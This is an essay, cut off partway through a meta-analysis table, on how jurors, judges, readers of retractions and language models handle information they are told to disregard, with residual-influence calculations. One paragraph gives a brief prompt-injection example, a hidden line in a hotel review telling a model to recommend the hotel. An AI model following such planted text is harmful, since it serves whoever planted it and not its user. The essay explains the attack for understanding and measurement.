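# Teaching models to disregard information they have already read

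## What it means to disregard something already read

To disregard information is to judge as if one had never read or heard it, even though one still remembers it. Courts ask this of jurors when a witness says something the jury should not have heard. Journals and newspapers ask it of readers when they retract something they published. People now ask it of language models too, because they read long files of messages, notes and search results, some of which are no longer valid.

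Suppose a police officer testifies that the defendant confessed. The judge then rules the confession inadmissible and tells the jury to disregard it, a plain instruction known as an admonition. The jurors must decide on the rest of the evidence, even though they still remember the confession. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, can face a similar problem. While drawing up a budget, it reads in an email that a supplier will charge $48,000. Twenty messages later, the supplier withdraws that figure and promises a new one. The agent must estimate the cost from whatever else is in the file, even though the $48,000 is still in the text it works from.

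Jurors may be unable to disregard what they have heard. In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, the law professor Sklansky (2013) recounts that the US Supreme Court held in *Jackson v. Denno* that courts cannot trust juries to ignore a confession that turns out to be inadmissible. An agent has to disregard information for more ordinary reasons. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) gives the examples of a user moving house, a price changing and someone revising a plan.

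Disregarding succeeds when the juror's vote or the agent's estimate matches the answer of a comparable reader who never saw the content. That answer is the never-exposed baseline. Jury researchers can estimate it by giving a separate group of mock jurors the same trial without the forbidden item. According to *Can jurors disregard inadmissible evidence?*, jurors who hear inadmissible evidence are more likely to convict than jurors who do not, even when the admissible evidence is the same.

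Nobody can hear the same case twice with a fresh mind, so for people the baseline always comes from somebody else. An experimenter can run the same model on the text with and without the information. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) did this for each question, comparing a clean conversation with one in which a user had insisted on a wrong answer. The comparison still needs care, because cutting a sentence also shortens the text. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by replacing an irrelevant number with a string of X's of the same length.

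### What disregarding is not

Sklansky argues that courts generally ask jurors not to use what they remember, rather than to forget it, and that all of law assumes people can put some facts aside. Judges who doubt that jurors can disregard evidence often describe the task as forgetting. Forgetting may even be the wrong goal. Bjork and Bjork (2003), in *Intentional Forgetting Can Increase, Not Decrease, Residual Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information*, asked some participants to forget a set of non-famous names and others to remember them. Those told to forget were later more likely to mistake the names for famous ones. Names that people try to forget stay in memory at essentially full strength but become harder to recall. Plausibly, the names still felt familiar, but participants could no longer say why.

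Not mentioning the content doesn't prove that it was disregarded, either. People often cannot tell what has shaped their judgment, so a juror may never mention the confession in the jury room and still rely on it. Conversely, an agent that writes "the earlier quotation of $48,000 no longer applies" has mentioned the figure without using it. *PACMI* (2026), a work on agents' long-term memory, makes this distinction in its scoring rules. An answer counts as reusing an outdated memory if it treats the memory as current, but not if it mentions the memory only as a contrast or as history.

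A model can disobey an instruction in a text without disregarding the text. Prompt injection is text planted in material that a model reads, written to make the model follow someone other than its user or operator. Suppose a line hidden in a hotel review orders the model to recommend the hotel. The model could refuse and still describe the hotel more warmly than it would have without the line.

Disregarding content also takes more than believing it is false. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which something remembered about a user had gone out of date, and found that models that recognized a memory was outdated did not always apply the update. Psychologists call the human version the continued influence effect, in which a claim keeps affecting people's reasoning after they have read and understood its retraction.

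### Two hard cases

The definition can give the wrong result when the withdrawn content led the agent to information that is still valid. Suppose the agent thought the $48,000 quotation was surprisingly high, opened the supplier's contract to check, and found a $3,000 delivery fee. The supplier then withdraws the quotation, but the fee still applies. An agent that had never seen the quotation might not have opened the contract, so the definition, read literally, would have the agent leave a real cost out of the budget. The baseline therefore has to be a reader who has all the same valid material, including the contract, and lacks only the withdrawn figure.

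The agent must also drop any conclusion that rested on the figure alone, such as an "over budget" note it made because of the $48,000. *STALE* found that models find this kind of follow-on revision especially hard.

Content can also change how a reader interprets everything after it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, illustrate this with a passage about arranging things into piles and finding the right facilities, which is baffling until one learns that its title is "washing clothes". Similarly, a juror who has heard a confession may see guilt in the defendant's nervousness on arrest. The nervousness is legitimate evidence, but giving it extra weight because of the confession is not legitimate. That extra weight counts as influence of the confession, because a juror who never heard the confession also hears about the nervousness and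 makes less of it.

The other hard case is true content. Wistrich and colleagues distinguish rules that exclude evidence to make fact-finding more accurate from rules that exclude it to serve another policy, such as protecting attorney-client privilege. A judge who learns what the defendant told a lawyer and successfully disregards it may well reach a less accurate verdict. The law accepts this loss of accuracy, so accuracy cannot be the test of whether someone has disregarded information.

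The same caution applies to experiments on models. In one condition, Shnaidman left the user's insistence in the conversation and added trusted evidence drawn from the benchmark's own answers. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 37% when the model was only asked to ignore the insistence, and the wrong answer became less probable than in the clean conversation. This result is good for the user, but it doesn't show whether the model disregarded anything, since the evidence gave it the right answer. A fair test would compare it with a model that had the same evidence but never saw the insistence.

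### Measuring what remains

Residual influence is the share of the content's original effect that survives the instruction to disregard it. Computing it takes three conditions:

$$R = \frac{\text{told to ignore} - \text{never exposed}}{\text{exposed, no instruction} - \text{never exposed}}$$

In an invented example, 20% of mock jurors vote to convict when they never hear a confession, 70% when they hear it and get no instruction, and 50% when they hear it and the judge then tells them to disregard it. The confession added 50 percentage points, and 30 of them remain after the judge's instruction, so R = 30/50 = 0.6.

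If the admonished jurors had convicted at a rate of 20%, R would be 0, and as a group they would have disregarded the confession. At 70%, R would be 1, and the admonition would have had no effect. At 80%, R would be 1.2, which is a backfire because the confession would have influenced the jurors more than if they had been given no instruction. At 10%, R would be −0.2, which is an overcorrection because hearing evidence against the defendant would have pushed the conviction rate below the baseline.

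Real values vary a lot. Shnaidman recorded the probability that models gave to the wrong answer the user had pushed. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on questions about common misconceptions, it was 0.166 in the clean conversation, 0.897 after the user's insistence and 0.665 after the user asked the model to ignore that insistence. This gives R ≈ 0.68. The larger Qwen2.5-7B comes out at about 0.01 on the same questions, while Mistral-7B, on a harder set, comes out at 0.80. (The conversations also contained the models' own replies under pressure, so some of what remained may be consistency with their earlier answers.)

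R is also an average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. On 38% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the wrong answer a higher probability than in the clean conversation, even though its R value is close to what perfect disregarding would produce.

A further trap is that the instruction can have an effect of its own. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had language models grade texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a short note in view. The note called the text a revision, numbered the attempt and gave an irrelevant low score from a supposed earlier round. On one summarization task, GPT-4.1's average grades were as follows:

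| | No note in view | Note in view |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.245 | 3.817 |
| Warning to disregard the note | 4.500 | 4.043 |

The warning raised grades even when there was no note to disregard, so grades given with both the note and the warning are better compared with the warned baseline of 4.500, which differs only in lacking the note. By that comparison, the note's effect is slightly larger with the warning than without it (R ≈ 1.07). Against the unwarned baseline of 4.245, the warning seems to remove about half of the effect (R ≈ 0.47). This correction is possible only in experiments that also give the instruction to a group that hasn't seen the information.

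R means little when exposure has little effect to begin with, and in that case only the three raw numbers are worth reading. Suppose the three conviction rates were 20%, 21% and 23%. R would be 3, which would look like a large backfire even though the rates differ by at most three percentage points. *LiMA*, a work on statistical methods, notes that when the total effect in the denominator of such a ratio is close to zero, chance variation alone can produce extreme values. Effects this small do occur in practice. Sklansky lists a 1998 experiment in which pretrial publicity did not raise conviction rates at all, while publicity plus an admonition slightly lowered them. Among the models that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B shifted its grades by only 0.009 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

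How low R needs to be depends on why the content is off limits. Sklansky points out that a rule meant to deter police misconduct can still do so even if some of the forbidden evidence has an influence. An agent that pays invoices needs a lower R.

### How a language model takes in text

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token. Its context is all the text it has when it answers, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents it has retrieved. A withdrawal adds text to the context but does not delete the sentence it withdraws.

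Models pass information between tokens through attention. At each position, an attention head (one of many small components in each layer of the model) compares a query with a key at every position up to that point. It turns the matches into weights that add up to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the information at those positions. In the standard design, a weight can be tiny but never exactly zero. The model also processes an instruction to ignore the $48,000 through attention, so the instruction can change the weights, but the figure stays in the sum.

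Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, show how this goes wrong when a value changes several times. If one current value and three old ones match the query equally well, the current one gets only a quarter of the attention the four share. The team trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the current value from the model's internal state. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%. The model had kept the update but failed to select it, and redirecting its attention corrected most such errors.

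Blocking a model's attention to a passage does not undo the passage's effect, though. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", and the model's score for "Berlin" fell. Stopping attention heads in the middle layers from reading the irrelevant text at the point where the model answers recovered almost none of the loss. Replacing those heads' output with their output from a run without the irrelevant text recovered 41–90% of it. Presumably the irrelevant text had already altered how the model processed the question.

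All of this concerns text that a model reads in its context. Models can also learn information through fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples that changes a finished model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. A claim learned this way can affect every later conversation, not just one, and nobody can remove it by deleting a passage, as they could with a figure in the context. The never-exposed model that serves as the baseline is now the model from before the fine-tuning.

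Models can fail to learn about retractions this way, including during their original training. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that models identified only 12–18% of a set of retracted articles as retracted, although these were high-profile cases and the training text had probably mentioned their retractions many times.

### Arguing from people to models

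The evidence on people is older than the evidence on language models, but using it to predict that models will fail in the same way requires assuming that they share the mechanism behind the human failures. That mechanism is itself open to dispute. Wistrich and colleagues describe three candidates: people may not want to ignore the content, trying to suppress a thought may keep it in mind, or the content may already have affected everything else they know.

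Whether models share the mechanism needs to be checked for each bias, because a general resemblance to humans is a poor guide. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested models for several human biases. The models moved in the human direction overall only on anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls a later estimate toward it. On the other biases, they mostly moved in the opposite direction.

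Even anchoring may work differently in a model than in people. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that an anchor had no effect on general-knowledge questions, where the model gave the answer it had learned. When asked about invented quantities, the model more or less repeated the anchor. People's responses fall between these two, and an anchor sways them substantially even when they have partial knowledge. The paper acknowledges that copying the anchor may be sensible when it is the only information available.

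A model may fail to disregard information even if it doesn't share the mechanism that makes jurors fail, but then it is less clear that the same remedy would work. A judge may persuade a juror to disregard a piece of evidence by explaining why it is unreliable. If a model fails because old figures outweigh the current one in its attention, only an experiment on models can show whether such an explanation helps.

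## What judges' instructions to disregard do to jurors

Besides an admonition, a judge can give jurors a limiting instruction, which lets them use a piece of evidence for one purpose but not for another. Suppose a defendant testifies, and the prosecutor reveals his criminal record. The judge may tell the jurors that they can use the record to decide whether to believe his testimony, but not to decide whether he is the kind of person who commits crimes. Sklansky quotes the judge Learned Hand, who thought that limiting instructions require a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers.

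The never-exposed baseline suits admonitions much better than limiting instructions. Jurors who fully obey a limiting instruction may still trust the defendant less because of his criminal record, and so convict him more often than jurors who never heard about it. A conviction rate above the baseline therefore shows that an admonition has partly failed, but it doesn't show that anyone disobeyed a limiting instruction. Reviews of the research often group the two kinds of instruction together.

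US courts presume that jurors follow both kinds of instruction. Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025) dates the presumption to an 1880 Supreme Court decision, before anyone had tested it experimentally. Judges have often doubted it. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson wrote that all practising lawyers know it is "unmitigated fiction".

### The average result

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, which combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants in all. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured, and a judge's instruction to ignore it did not remove the effect. Steblay and colleagues, as quoted by Sklansky, call the remaining effect small but "quite robust". It appeared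 whether the evidence helped the prosecution or the defence. The effect was smaller when the judge gave a reason for the ruling, and when the judge also reminded the jurors at the end of the trial to disregard anything ruled inadmissible.

Steblay and colleagues also looked at evidence that one side contested and the judge then allowed. The dispute drew attention to the evidence, which had a significant impact on verdicts. A lawyer's objection can therefore backfire even if the judge never tells jurors to disregard the evidence.

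The small effect is an average over very different kinds of evidence, some of which hardly influenced anyone in the first place. In a single large experiment, two kinds of evidence had widely different effects.

### A criminal record and a taped confession

Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, divided 1,432 people in the United States into 16 groups and asked them to imagine they were on a jury. Each person listened to about five minutes of evidence in the case against Jason Wells, who in most versions was charged only with stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. Six items pointed to his guilt and six to his innocence, so that reasonable people could disagree. Some groups also heard damaging information about his past, and others heard that an illegal wiretap had caught him admitting the theft. In some of these groups, the judge then told the jurors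 to disregard that information.

The team had meant to compare ways of undoing the harm that a criminal record does to a defendant, but they couldn't find any such harm. They tried five versions, in which either a coworker or a police officer spoke about Wells's past. The offences ranged from an attempted break-in elsewhere to a theft at the same workplace. Depending on the version, about 47% to 61% of people voted guilty, compared with 56% of those who heard nothing about his past. Chance could explain all of these differences.

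In 2024, Engel, Golder and Rahal wrote that they were now convinced that a criminal record doesn't make a guilty verdict more likely in an ambiguous case. The journal version, *Who is afraid of the pink elephant?* (2026), reports only that they failed to show such a bias. The second wording is better because an experiment with groups of about 80 people could easily miss a shift of ten percentage points. Earlier experiments produced conflicting results. Sklansky describes one from the London School of Economics in which a previous conviction hurt the defendant only if it was for a similar offence, and an admonition then removed the effect completely. In a 1985 experiment by Wissler and Saks, a criminal record made conviction more likely, and a limiting instruction did not correct this.

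The confession raised the share of guilty votes from 56% to 94%. Engel and colleagues report this result as odds, with 1.28 guilty votes for each vote of not guilty without the confession and 16 with it.

Four other groups heard the confession and then a different instruction each. The first was a plain admonition. The second explained that the wiretap had violated the defendant's constitutional rights. The third offered a 50-cent bonus for reaching the same verdict as most people who had never heard the confession. The fourth warned that it is difficult to disregard something one has heard, and asked people to try not to let it bias them. The table gives the results, with residual influence (R) calculated in two ways from the published odds.

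| What people heard | Odds of a guilty vote | Share voting guilty | R from shares | R from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confession | 1.28 | 56% | 0 | 0 |
| Confession, no instruction | 16.0 | 94% | 1 | 1 |
| Confession, plain admonition | 4.65 | 82% | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Confession, constitutional explanation | 4.74 | 83% | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Confession, bonus | 3.07 | 75% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Confession, warning and request for effort | 2.96 | 75% | 0.49 | 0.33 |

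The confession added 38 percentage points to the share voting guilty. After a plain admonition, 26 of those points remained, so R is about 0.69. The request for effort lowered R to about 0.49.

The last column measures the same thing on the scale of log-odds, which suits influences that multiply the odds. The confession multiplied the odds of a guilty vote by 12.5. After the plain admonition it still multiplied them by 3.63, and the ratio of the two logarithms is

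$$R_{\text{log-odds}} = \frac{\ln 3.63}{\ln 12.52} \approx 0.51$$

The two scales give different results because the confession had pushed guilty votes close to 100%, where even a large cut in its weight removes few of them. If everyone had given the confession half its weight on the log-odds scale, about 82% would still have voted guilty. For a defendant, the percentages matter more, since 26 more people in every hundred vote to convict him than if nobody had played the tape. The log-odds better measure how heavily people discounted the confession. On either scale, all four instructions reduced the confession's effect, but none came close to restoring the baseline.

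I would not read much into the ranking of the four, though. Each group had about 88 people, and chance could produce the gap between the plain admonition and the request for effort. The bonus is especially hard to interpret because a slim majority of people who never heard the confession had voted guilty, so anyone who predicted that majority correctly would have voted guilty too. The researchers also recruited the never-exposed group in their first wave, the group that heard the confession without an instruction in their fourth, and the instructed groups in their fifth. Differences between the waves can hardly explain a jump of 38 points, but they could shift the values of R somewhat.

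When the coworker had mentioned a previous conviction, only about 40% of people given the same request for effort voted guilty, compared with 56% of people who had heard nothing about the conviction. This looks like overcorrection, possibly for a bias that was never there. The difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

### Evidence that is harder to ignore

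Jurors find strong evidence hard to put aside, and the same may be true of vivid or odd evidence. In two experiments published in 2009, mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was neutral. When it was unusual, they leaned further towards conviction than both jurors in the control condition and jurors whom the judge had told to ignore a neutral item.

People told to disregard evidence can correct more for strong evidence than for weak evidence. Schul and Goren found in 1997 that people told to ignore strong testimony judged the defendant less guilty than people told to ignore weak testimony, although the strong testimony was more damaging when people were free to use it. They suggested that people adjust too far when they can see that something is likely to sway them. Weak evidence may still influence people because they don't think they need to correct for it.

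It may also matter which side the evidence helps. Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, showed 288 mock jurors videotapes of a simulated trial and collected verdicts before and after deliberation. The jurors followed the instruction to disregard evidence when it supported conviction, but not when it supported acquittal, perhaps because a juror who has heard good grounds for doubting the defendant's guilt does not want to convict him on a technicality. But the pattern is not general, since Steblay and colleagues found that both kinds of evidence still influenced verdicts despite the instruction.

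### When the instruction makes things worse

The best-known case of an instruction to disregard backfiring comes from the Chicago Jury Project, a University of Chicago research programme of the 1950s. Mock jurors set damages in a car collision case, and some of them learned that the defendant had insurance. Those whom the judge told to disregard the insurance awarded more than those who heard about it without objection. According to *Can jurors disregard inadmissible evidence?*, the researcher concluded that awards would have been lower if nobody had drawn further attention to the insurance.

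In 1977 Wolf and Montgomery reported a similar result for a criminal case. Their mock jurors heard a police officer describe what he had seen on a stakeout. Jurors ignored the testimony when the judge only ruled it inadmissible, but used it when the judge also admonished them to disregard it. Sklansky points out that the objection in this trial was bizarre. The testimony was supposedly inadmissible because the stakeout did not legally extend to anything the officer observed about the defendant. Jurors may well resist an order to ignore an eyewitness for a reason like that, and it is hard to say whether they would have resisted if the reason had been sensible.

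Psychologists usually explain such results by reactance, the tendency to push back when somebody restricts one's freedom to choose. *Effects of prohibitive and informative judicial instructions on jury decision making* tested this by varying the tone of the instruction in a written case that 316 mock jurors read. Juries reacted against instructions that simply prohibited something, and followed informative ones more closely. A plainer explanation is that jurors learn something from the objection. As *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* suggests, it can reveal that a lawyer is worried about the testimony, which makes the testimony seem more important. (Thought suppression is another possible explanation.)

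Sklansky lists 33 published studies of instructions to mock jurors, the latest from 2008, and summarizes each result in a line or two. By a rough count of these summaries, the instruction made matters worse or merely drew attention to the evidence in five studies, failed in about a dozen, and at least partly succeeded in about half, often under particular conditions. One of the five tested a limiting instruction rather than an admonition, and none of the five is more recent than 1994. The list is incomplete, since Engel and colleagues cite two other reports of counterproductive admonitions, from 1989 and 1990.

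Newer experiments give little support to the idea that instructions to disregard often backfire. All four instructions about the wiretap lowered the share of guilty votes. In the second experiment of *Can jurors disregard inadmissible evidence?*, with 624 participants, the group that heard about an old conviction and received a plain admonition convicted more often than the other three groups, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. Some of the older backfires may also have been chance results from small samples. Backfire seems to be a real but occasional risk, and nobody can yet predict it reliably.

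### Whether judges do better

Judges know the rules of evidence and have practice applying them, so they might be able to disregard inadmissible evidence even though jurors fail to. When a judge decides a case without a jury, appeals courts generally presume that the judge ignored any such evidence. Wistrich and colleagues tested this presumption by giving trial judges seven invented scenarios.

Five kinds of forbidden information swayed the judges: what a party had demanded in settlement talks, a conversation protected by attorney-client privilege, the sexual history of a woman who said she had been raped, a plaintiff's criminal record, and information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing. This happened even when the judges had ruled the information inadmissible themselves. Two common explanations of jurors' failures are therefore unlikely here, because the judges can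 hardly have misunderstood their own rulings and had little reason to resent orders they had given themselves.

The judges did succeed in two situations. They ignored information that the police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to counsel. They also decided whether the police had had sufficient grounds for a search without being influenced by what the search turned up. The second result is surprising because people generally find it hard to ignore how a past decision turned out when they judge it. Wistrich and colleagues note that both situations directly involved constitutional rights. Judges may care more about the rules protecting these rights than about the others, or may have had more practice with them.

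Wistrich and colleagues conclude that judges generally cannot avoid being influenced by relevant but inadmissible information. They recommend that a judge who supervises settlement talks should not then decide the same case. They also favour jury trials over trials by a judge alone, because a judge can often keep inadmissible evidence from a jury but has to look at it to rule on whether to admit it.

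### Failing or falling short

Lawyers and scholars draw opposite conclusions from the same results. The article from Stetson University reprints part of a legal brief about a recorded interrogation in which a detective tells the suspect "I know that you were right there". The brief argues that no instruction could cure the effect of such remarks and that the court should cut them from the recording. It supports this by quoting the finding of Steblay and colleagues that a small but robust effect survives an admonition. Sklansky quotes the same passage as evidence that instructions work, though imperfectly. In terms of R, the meta-analysis supports both the brief's claim that the value is above zero and Sklansky's claim that it is below one.

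(The brief also quotes Sklansky's sentence that evidentiary instructions "do not work". That sentence states the conventional wisdom, and Sklansky goes on to reject it.)

Sklansky argues that an instruction to disregard evidence doesn't have to remove all of its influence. Witnesses, lawyers and judges all make mistakes, so the remaining influence matters only if it adds appreciably to the errors that trials contain anyway. This standard is reasonable for much of the evidence that jurors hear by accident, but much harder to accept for the wiretapped confession, which raised guilty votes by 26 percentage points even after a plain admonition. Sklansky doesn't claim that instructions can cure everything, though, and the Supreme Court has made exceptions. In *Bruton v. United States*, for example, it held that jurors cannot be trusted to use a confession against the defendant who made it while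 ignoring it when they judge a co-defendant.

Sceptics also appeal to the story model, the leading theory of how jurors reason. It holds that jurors fit the evidence into a story about what happened, then interpret each further item in light of that story. To remove one item afterwards, they would have to work out what story they would have told without it, which sounds impossible. Sklansky replies that jurors revise their stories throughout a trial, as new witnesses contradict old ones, and might drop an item in the same way. That seems right, but it shows only that the story model is compatible with jurors disregarding evidence. Experiments are needed to find out whether they actually do.

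Sklansky thinks that most of the experiments' weaknesses make instructions look less effective than they are. Some studies compare admonished jurors only with jurors who never heard the evidence. This gives the numerator of R but not the denominator, so it can show that an instruction was imperfect but not whether it had any effect. Other studies use instructions that would not help even if jurors followed them. One instruction told mock jurors in a bank robbery case to use the defendant's record only as far as it helped to identify the robber, so a juror who thought "he has done it before, so it was probably him" would have been following it.

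It is also a mistake to treat the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof that an instruction did nothing. *Can jurors disregard inadmissible evidence?* comes close to this when it presents its results as another demonstration that plain admonitions fail to protect defendants. In that experiment, hearing about the old conviction had not measurably raised the conviction rate, so there was little effect for an admonition to remove. The article acknowledges that this may explain the result.

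Most mock jurors also decide alone, whereas real jurors have to defend their views to one another. Sklansky describes a 1994 experiment by Kerwin and Shaffer in which an instruction to disregard appeared wholly effective for people who deliberated but only partly effective for people who did not. The deliberating jurors changed their verdicts without changing their private beliefs about the defendant's guilt. A changed verdict is enough for a court, but a study that asks people whether they *believe* the defendant is guilty may miss an instruction that worked.

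There is still little evidence that deliberation helps jurors disregard information. Only four of the tests that Steblay and colleagues pooled measured verdicts after deliberation. Temple Law School's *Your Bias Is Rubbing Off on Me* (2019) describes a more recent study in which mock juries deliberated after some of their members had seen hostile pretrial publicity about the defendant. It concludes that telling jurors to decide only on what they heard in court had limited effect.

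Sklansky worries more about which results get published and repeated than about lawyers' frequent complaint that mock jurors are students or volunteers with nothing at stake. Comparisons with real jurors have not found major, consistent differences in how the two groups reason. But many researchers expect instructions to fail, and a finding that jurors are biased is easier to publish than a finding of no effect. The London School of Economics experiment is his best example of what can happen to a result that contradicts this expectation. Later authors variously reported that its admonition had worked in only one of its two cases, had helped slightly, or had not helped at all.

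Steblay and colleagues calculated how many unpublished studies with null results it would take to cancel their findings, and the number was large enough to suggest that the effects are real. But the calculation doesn't measure how much selective publication has inflated the effects, so the residual influence of inadmissible evidence may be somewhat smaller than the published experiments suggest.

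## Why retracted claims keep influencing people

A retraction takes away the reason for believing a claim, whereas a judge can exclude a confession without implying that it is false. In the wiretap experiment, the police had broken the law, but the defendant really had admitted the theft. A juror who relied on the tape disobeyed an instruction but may well have reasoned correctly about the facts. People often keep reasoning from a claim even after it has been retracted. According to *Evaluation of a template for countering misinformation*, this continued influence effect occurs even when they understand, believe and later remember the correction.

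### The warehouse fire

Much of the research uses a story about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow devised the story for an experiment in 1988, and Johnson and Seifert adapted it at the University of Michigan. Later researchers usually cite Johnson and Seifert's 1994 article, but the pair had already described versions of the experiment in two conference papers.

The earlier study, Johnson and Seifert's *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages about the fire, one to a page, and told them not to turn back. The fifth message reported that a storage closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Other messages described oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Near the end, a police investigator reported that the closet had been empty.

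The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten of its questions had no answer in the messages, so the students had to infer, for example, what caused the fumes or why an insurer might refuse to pay. The last two questions asked whether they had noticed any corrections. A coder who didn't know which version each student had read counted the answers that fitted a fire caused by carelessly stored paint and gas.

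Students who read the retraction near the end gave an average of 3.5 such answers, although every one of them recalled the retraction. Students who had only ever read that the closet was empty gave 1.3. (This baseline is above zero because people can suspect carelessness without having heard about any paint.)

Residual influence, or R, also requires a group that reads the claim and never sees a retraction. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, included one in an experiment with 61 students. That group averaged 3.88 answers blaming the paint and gas, compared with 3.40 for students who read the retraction. A third group read that the closet was empty and that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. They averaged 1.13, which can serve as an approximate baseline:

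$$R = \frac{3.40 - 1.13}{3.88 - 1.13} \approx 0.83$$

Chance could explain the small difference between 3.88 and 3.40, so the retraction may have achieved nothing at all.

Researchers can miss most of a retracted claim's influence if they only ask about it directly. Across the three groups, about 65% of the students referred to the paint or gas at least once without noting any correction, but only 13% blamed the paint or gas when asked directly what was responsible for the fire.

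### Why the retraction fails

Johnson and Seifert think the retraction leaves a gap in the story. Paint and gas explain the oily smoke and the explosions, and without them the reader has no cause for the fire. If this is right, claims that explain something should be more likely to keep influencing readers after a retraction than details mentioned in passing, and giving readers a new cause should weaken the old one's influence.

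The students who read about the shop across the street provided a test of the first prediction. When asked, 80% of them remembered what the shop sold, but the group rarely used it to explain the fire. Remembering the paint and gas was therefore not enough to make students blame them for the fire.

A second experiment, with 81 students, tested whether giving people a new cause for the fire would weaken the retracted claim's influence. Some students read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums, which suggested arson. The table gives the average number of answers that fitted each cause.

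| What students read | Paint and gas | Arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint in the closet, no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint, then a retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint, then a retraction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Empty closet, signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The retraction alone barely changed students' answers. When students also read about signs of arson, their answers came close to those of students who had never read about the paint. This is the best-known evidence for offering an alternative explanation, but no group read about both the paint and the arson without a retraction. Such a group might also have blamed the paint less, simply because the rags made arson a more likely cause.

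Even students who had read the alternative explanation, arson, referred to the paint or gas an average of 3.25 times without noting the correction, compared with 3.47 times for students who saw no retraction. Some of these references came from summaries the students wrote from memory, in which they may just have been retelling the reports.

Another explanation is that people fail to retrieve the retraction when they need it. A question about explosions readily brings gas cylinders to mind, but not necessarily the later message that the closet was empty. *Can you believe it?* (Ecker and Antonio, 2021) distinguishes this from a failure to integrate the retraction with the claim. Both accounts are compatible with students recalling the retraction when asked about corrections, since that question is a much better cue than one about fumes.

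If retrieval is the problem, reminders should help, and there is some evidence that they do. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that simple reminders designed to keep a correction accessible made its effects last longer. But retrieval does not easily explain the arson result. The paint influenced students who received the alternative less than those who received only the retraction, even though fewer of them recalled the retraction (75% compared with 95%).

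The third explanation is familiarity. A claim that people have encountered several times may feel true even when they no longer remember where it came from. If so, claims repeated before the correction should be harder to correct, and a correction that repeats the claim might even strengthen it. *Misinformation and Its Correction* (Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, 2012) therefore recommended emphasizing the facts and not repeating the myth.

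The fire experiments give little support to the worry about repeating a claim to deny it. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow found continued influence whether or not the correction restated what the closet had supposedly contained. In Johnson and Seifert's 1992 experiment, a direct statement that there had been no paint or gas cylinders in the closet led to slightly fewer references to them than a roundabout correction did, though chance could explain the difference.

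Readers may also have drawn conclusions from the claim before they learned that it was false. Someone who decided that the owner was careless may still think so after they stop believing the claim about the paint. The 1992 experiment tested this by giving some students the retraction immediately after the claim, before they had read about the smoke or the explosions. These students had little time to draw conclusions, but they still averaged 4.0 answers blaming the paint and gas, no fewer than the 3.5 averaged by students who read the retraction late. People must therefore sometimes draw new conclusions from a claim after reading that it is false.

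These explanations are compatible. People may look for a cause because the story has a gap, and they may recall the paint but not its retraction because of poor retrieval.

*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a correction* tested corrections that added that the false report had been a lie or an honest mistake. These worked no better than simply labelling it false. This later result fits the gap explanation particularly well, because knowing that somebody lied about the paint doesn't explain why the warehouse burned down. In a new story with the same structure, the paper also found that far fewer people both acknowledged the correction and still used the false claim, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the warehouse story.

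### Four meta-analyses that seem to disagree

Researchers have pooled the experiments several times, and their estimates of the remaining influence range from large to almost none. Much of the confusion comes from comparing different groups. The *correction effect* is the difference between people who read only the claim and people who also read a correction. *Persistence* is the difference between people who read both the claim and its correction and people who read neither. A correction can have a large effect and still leave a lot of persistence.

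Most of the results here are values of *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, combined 52 sets of results from 6,878 people and found large effects throughout. False claims shifted beliefs by 2.41 to 3.08, corrections shifted them back by 1.14 to 1.33, and the influence that remained after correction was 0.75 to 1.06. Walter and Murphy (2018) pooled 65 studies and found that corrections had a medium-sized effect (correlation of .35).

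*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) examined persistence in 32 studies with 6,527 participants. It found a correlation of r = −.05, which was barely statistically significant (p = .045). The minus sign means that corrections did not fully remove the claim's effect. The fourth meta-analysis (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) covered false claims about science and originally included 205 effects and 60,861 people. The table uses its later, corrected figures and converts correlations to d, ignoring their signs.

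| Meta-analysis | Correction effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2017 | 1.14 to 1.33 | 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Walter and Murphy, 2018 | about 0.75 | not the main question |
| Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019 | not the main question | about 0.10 |
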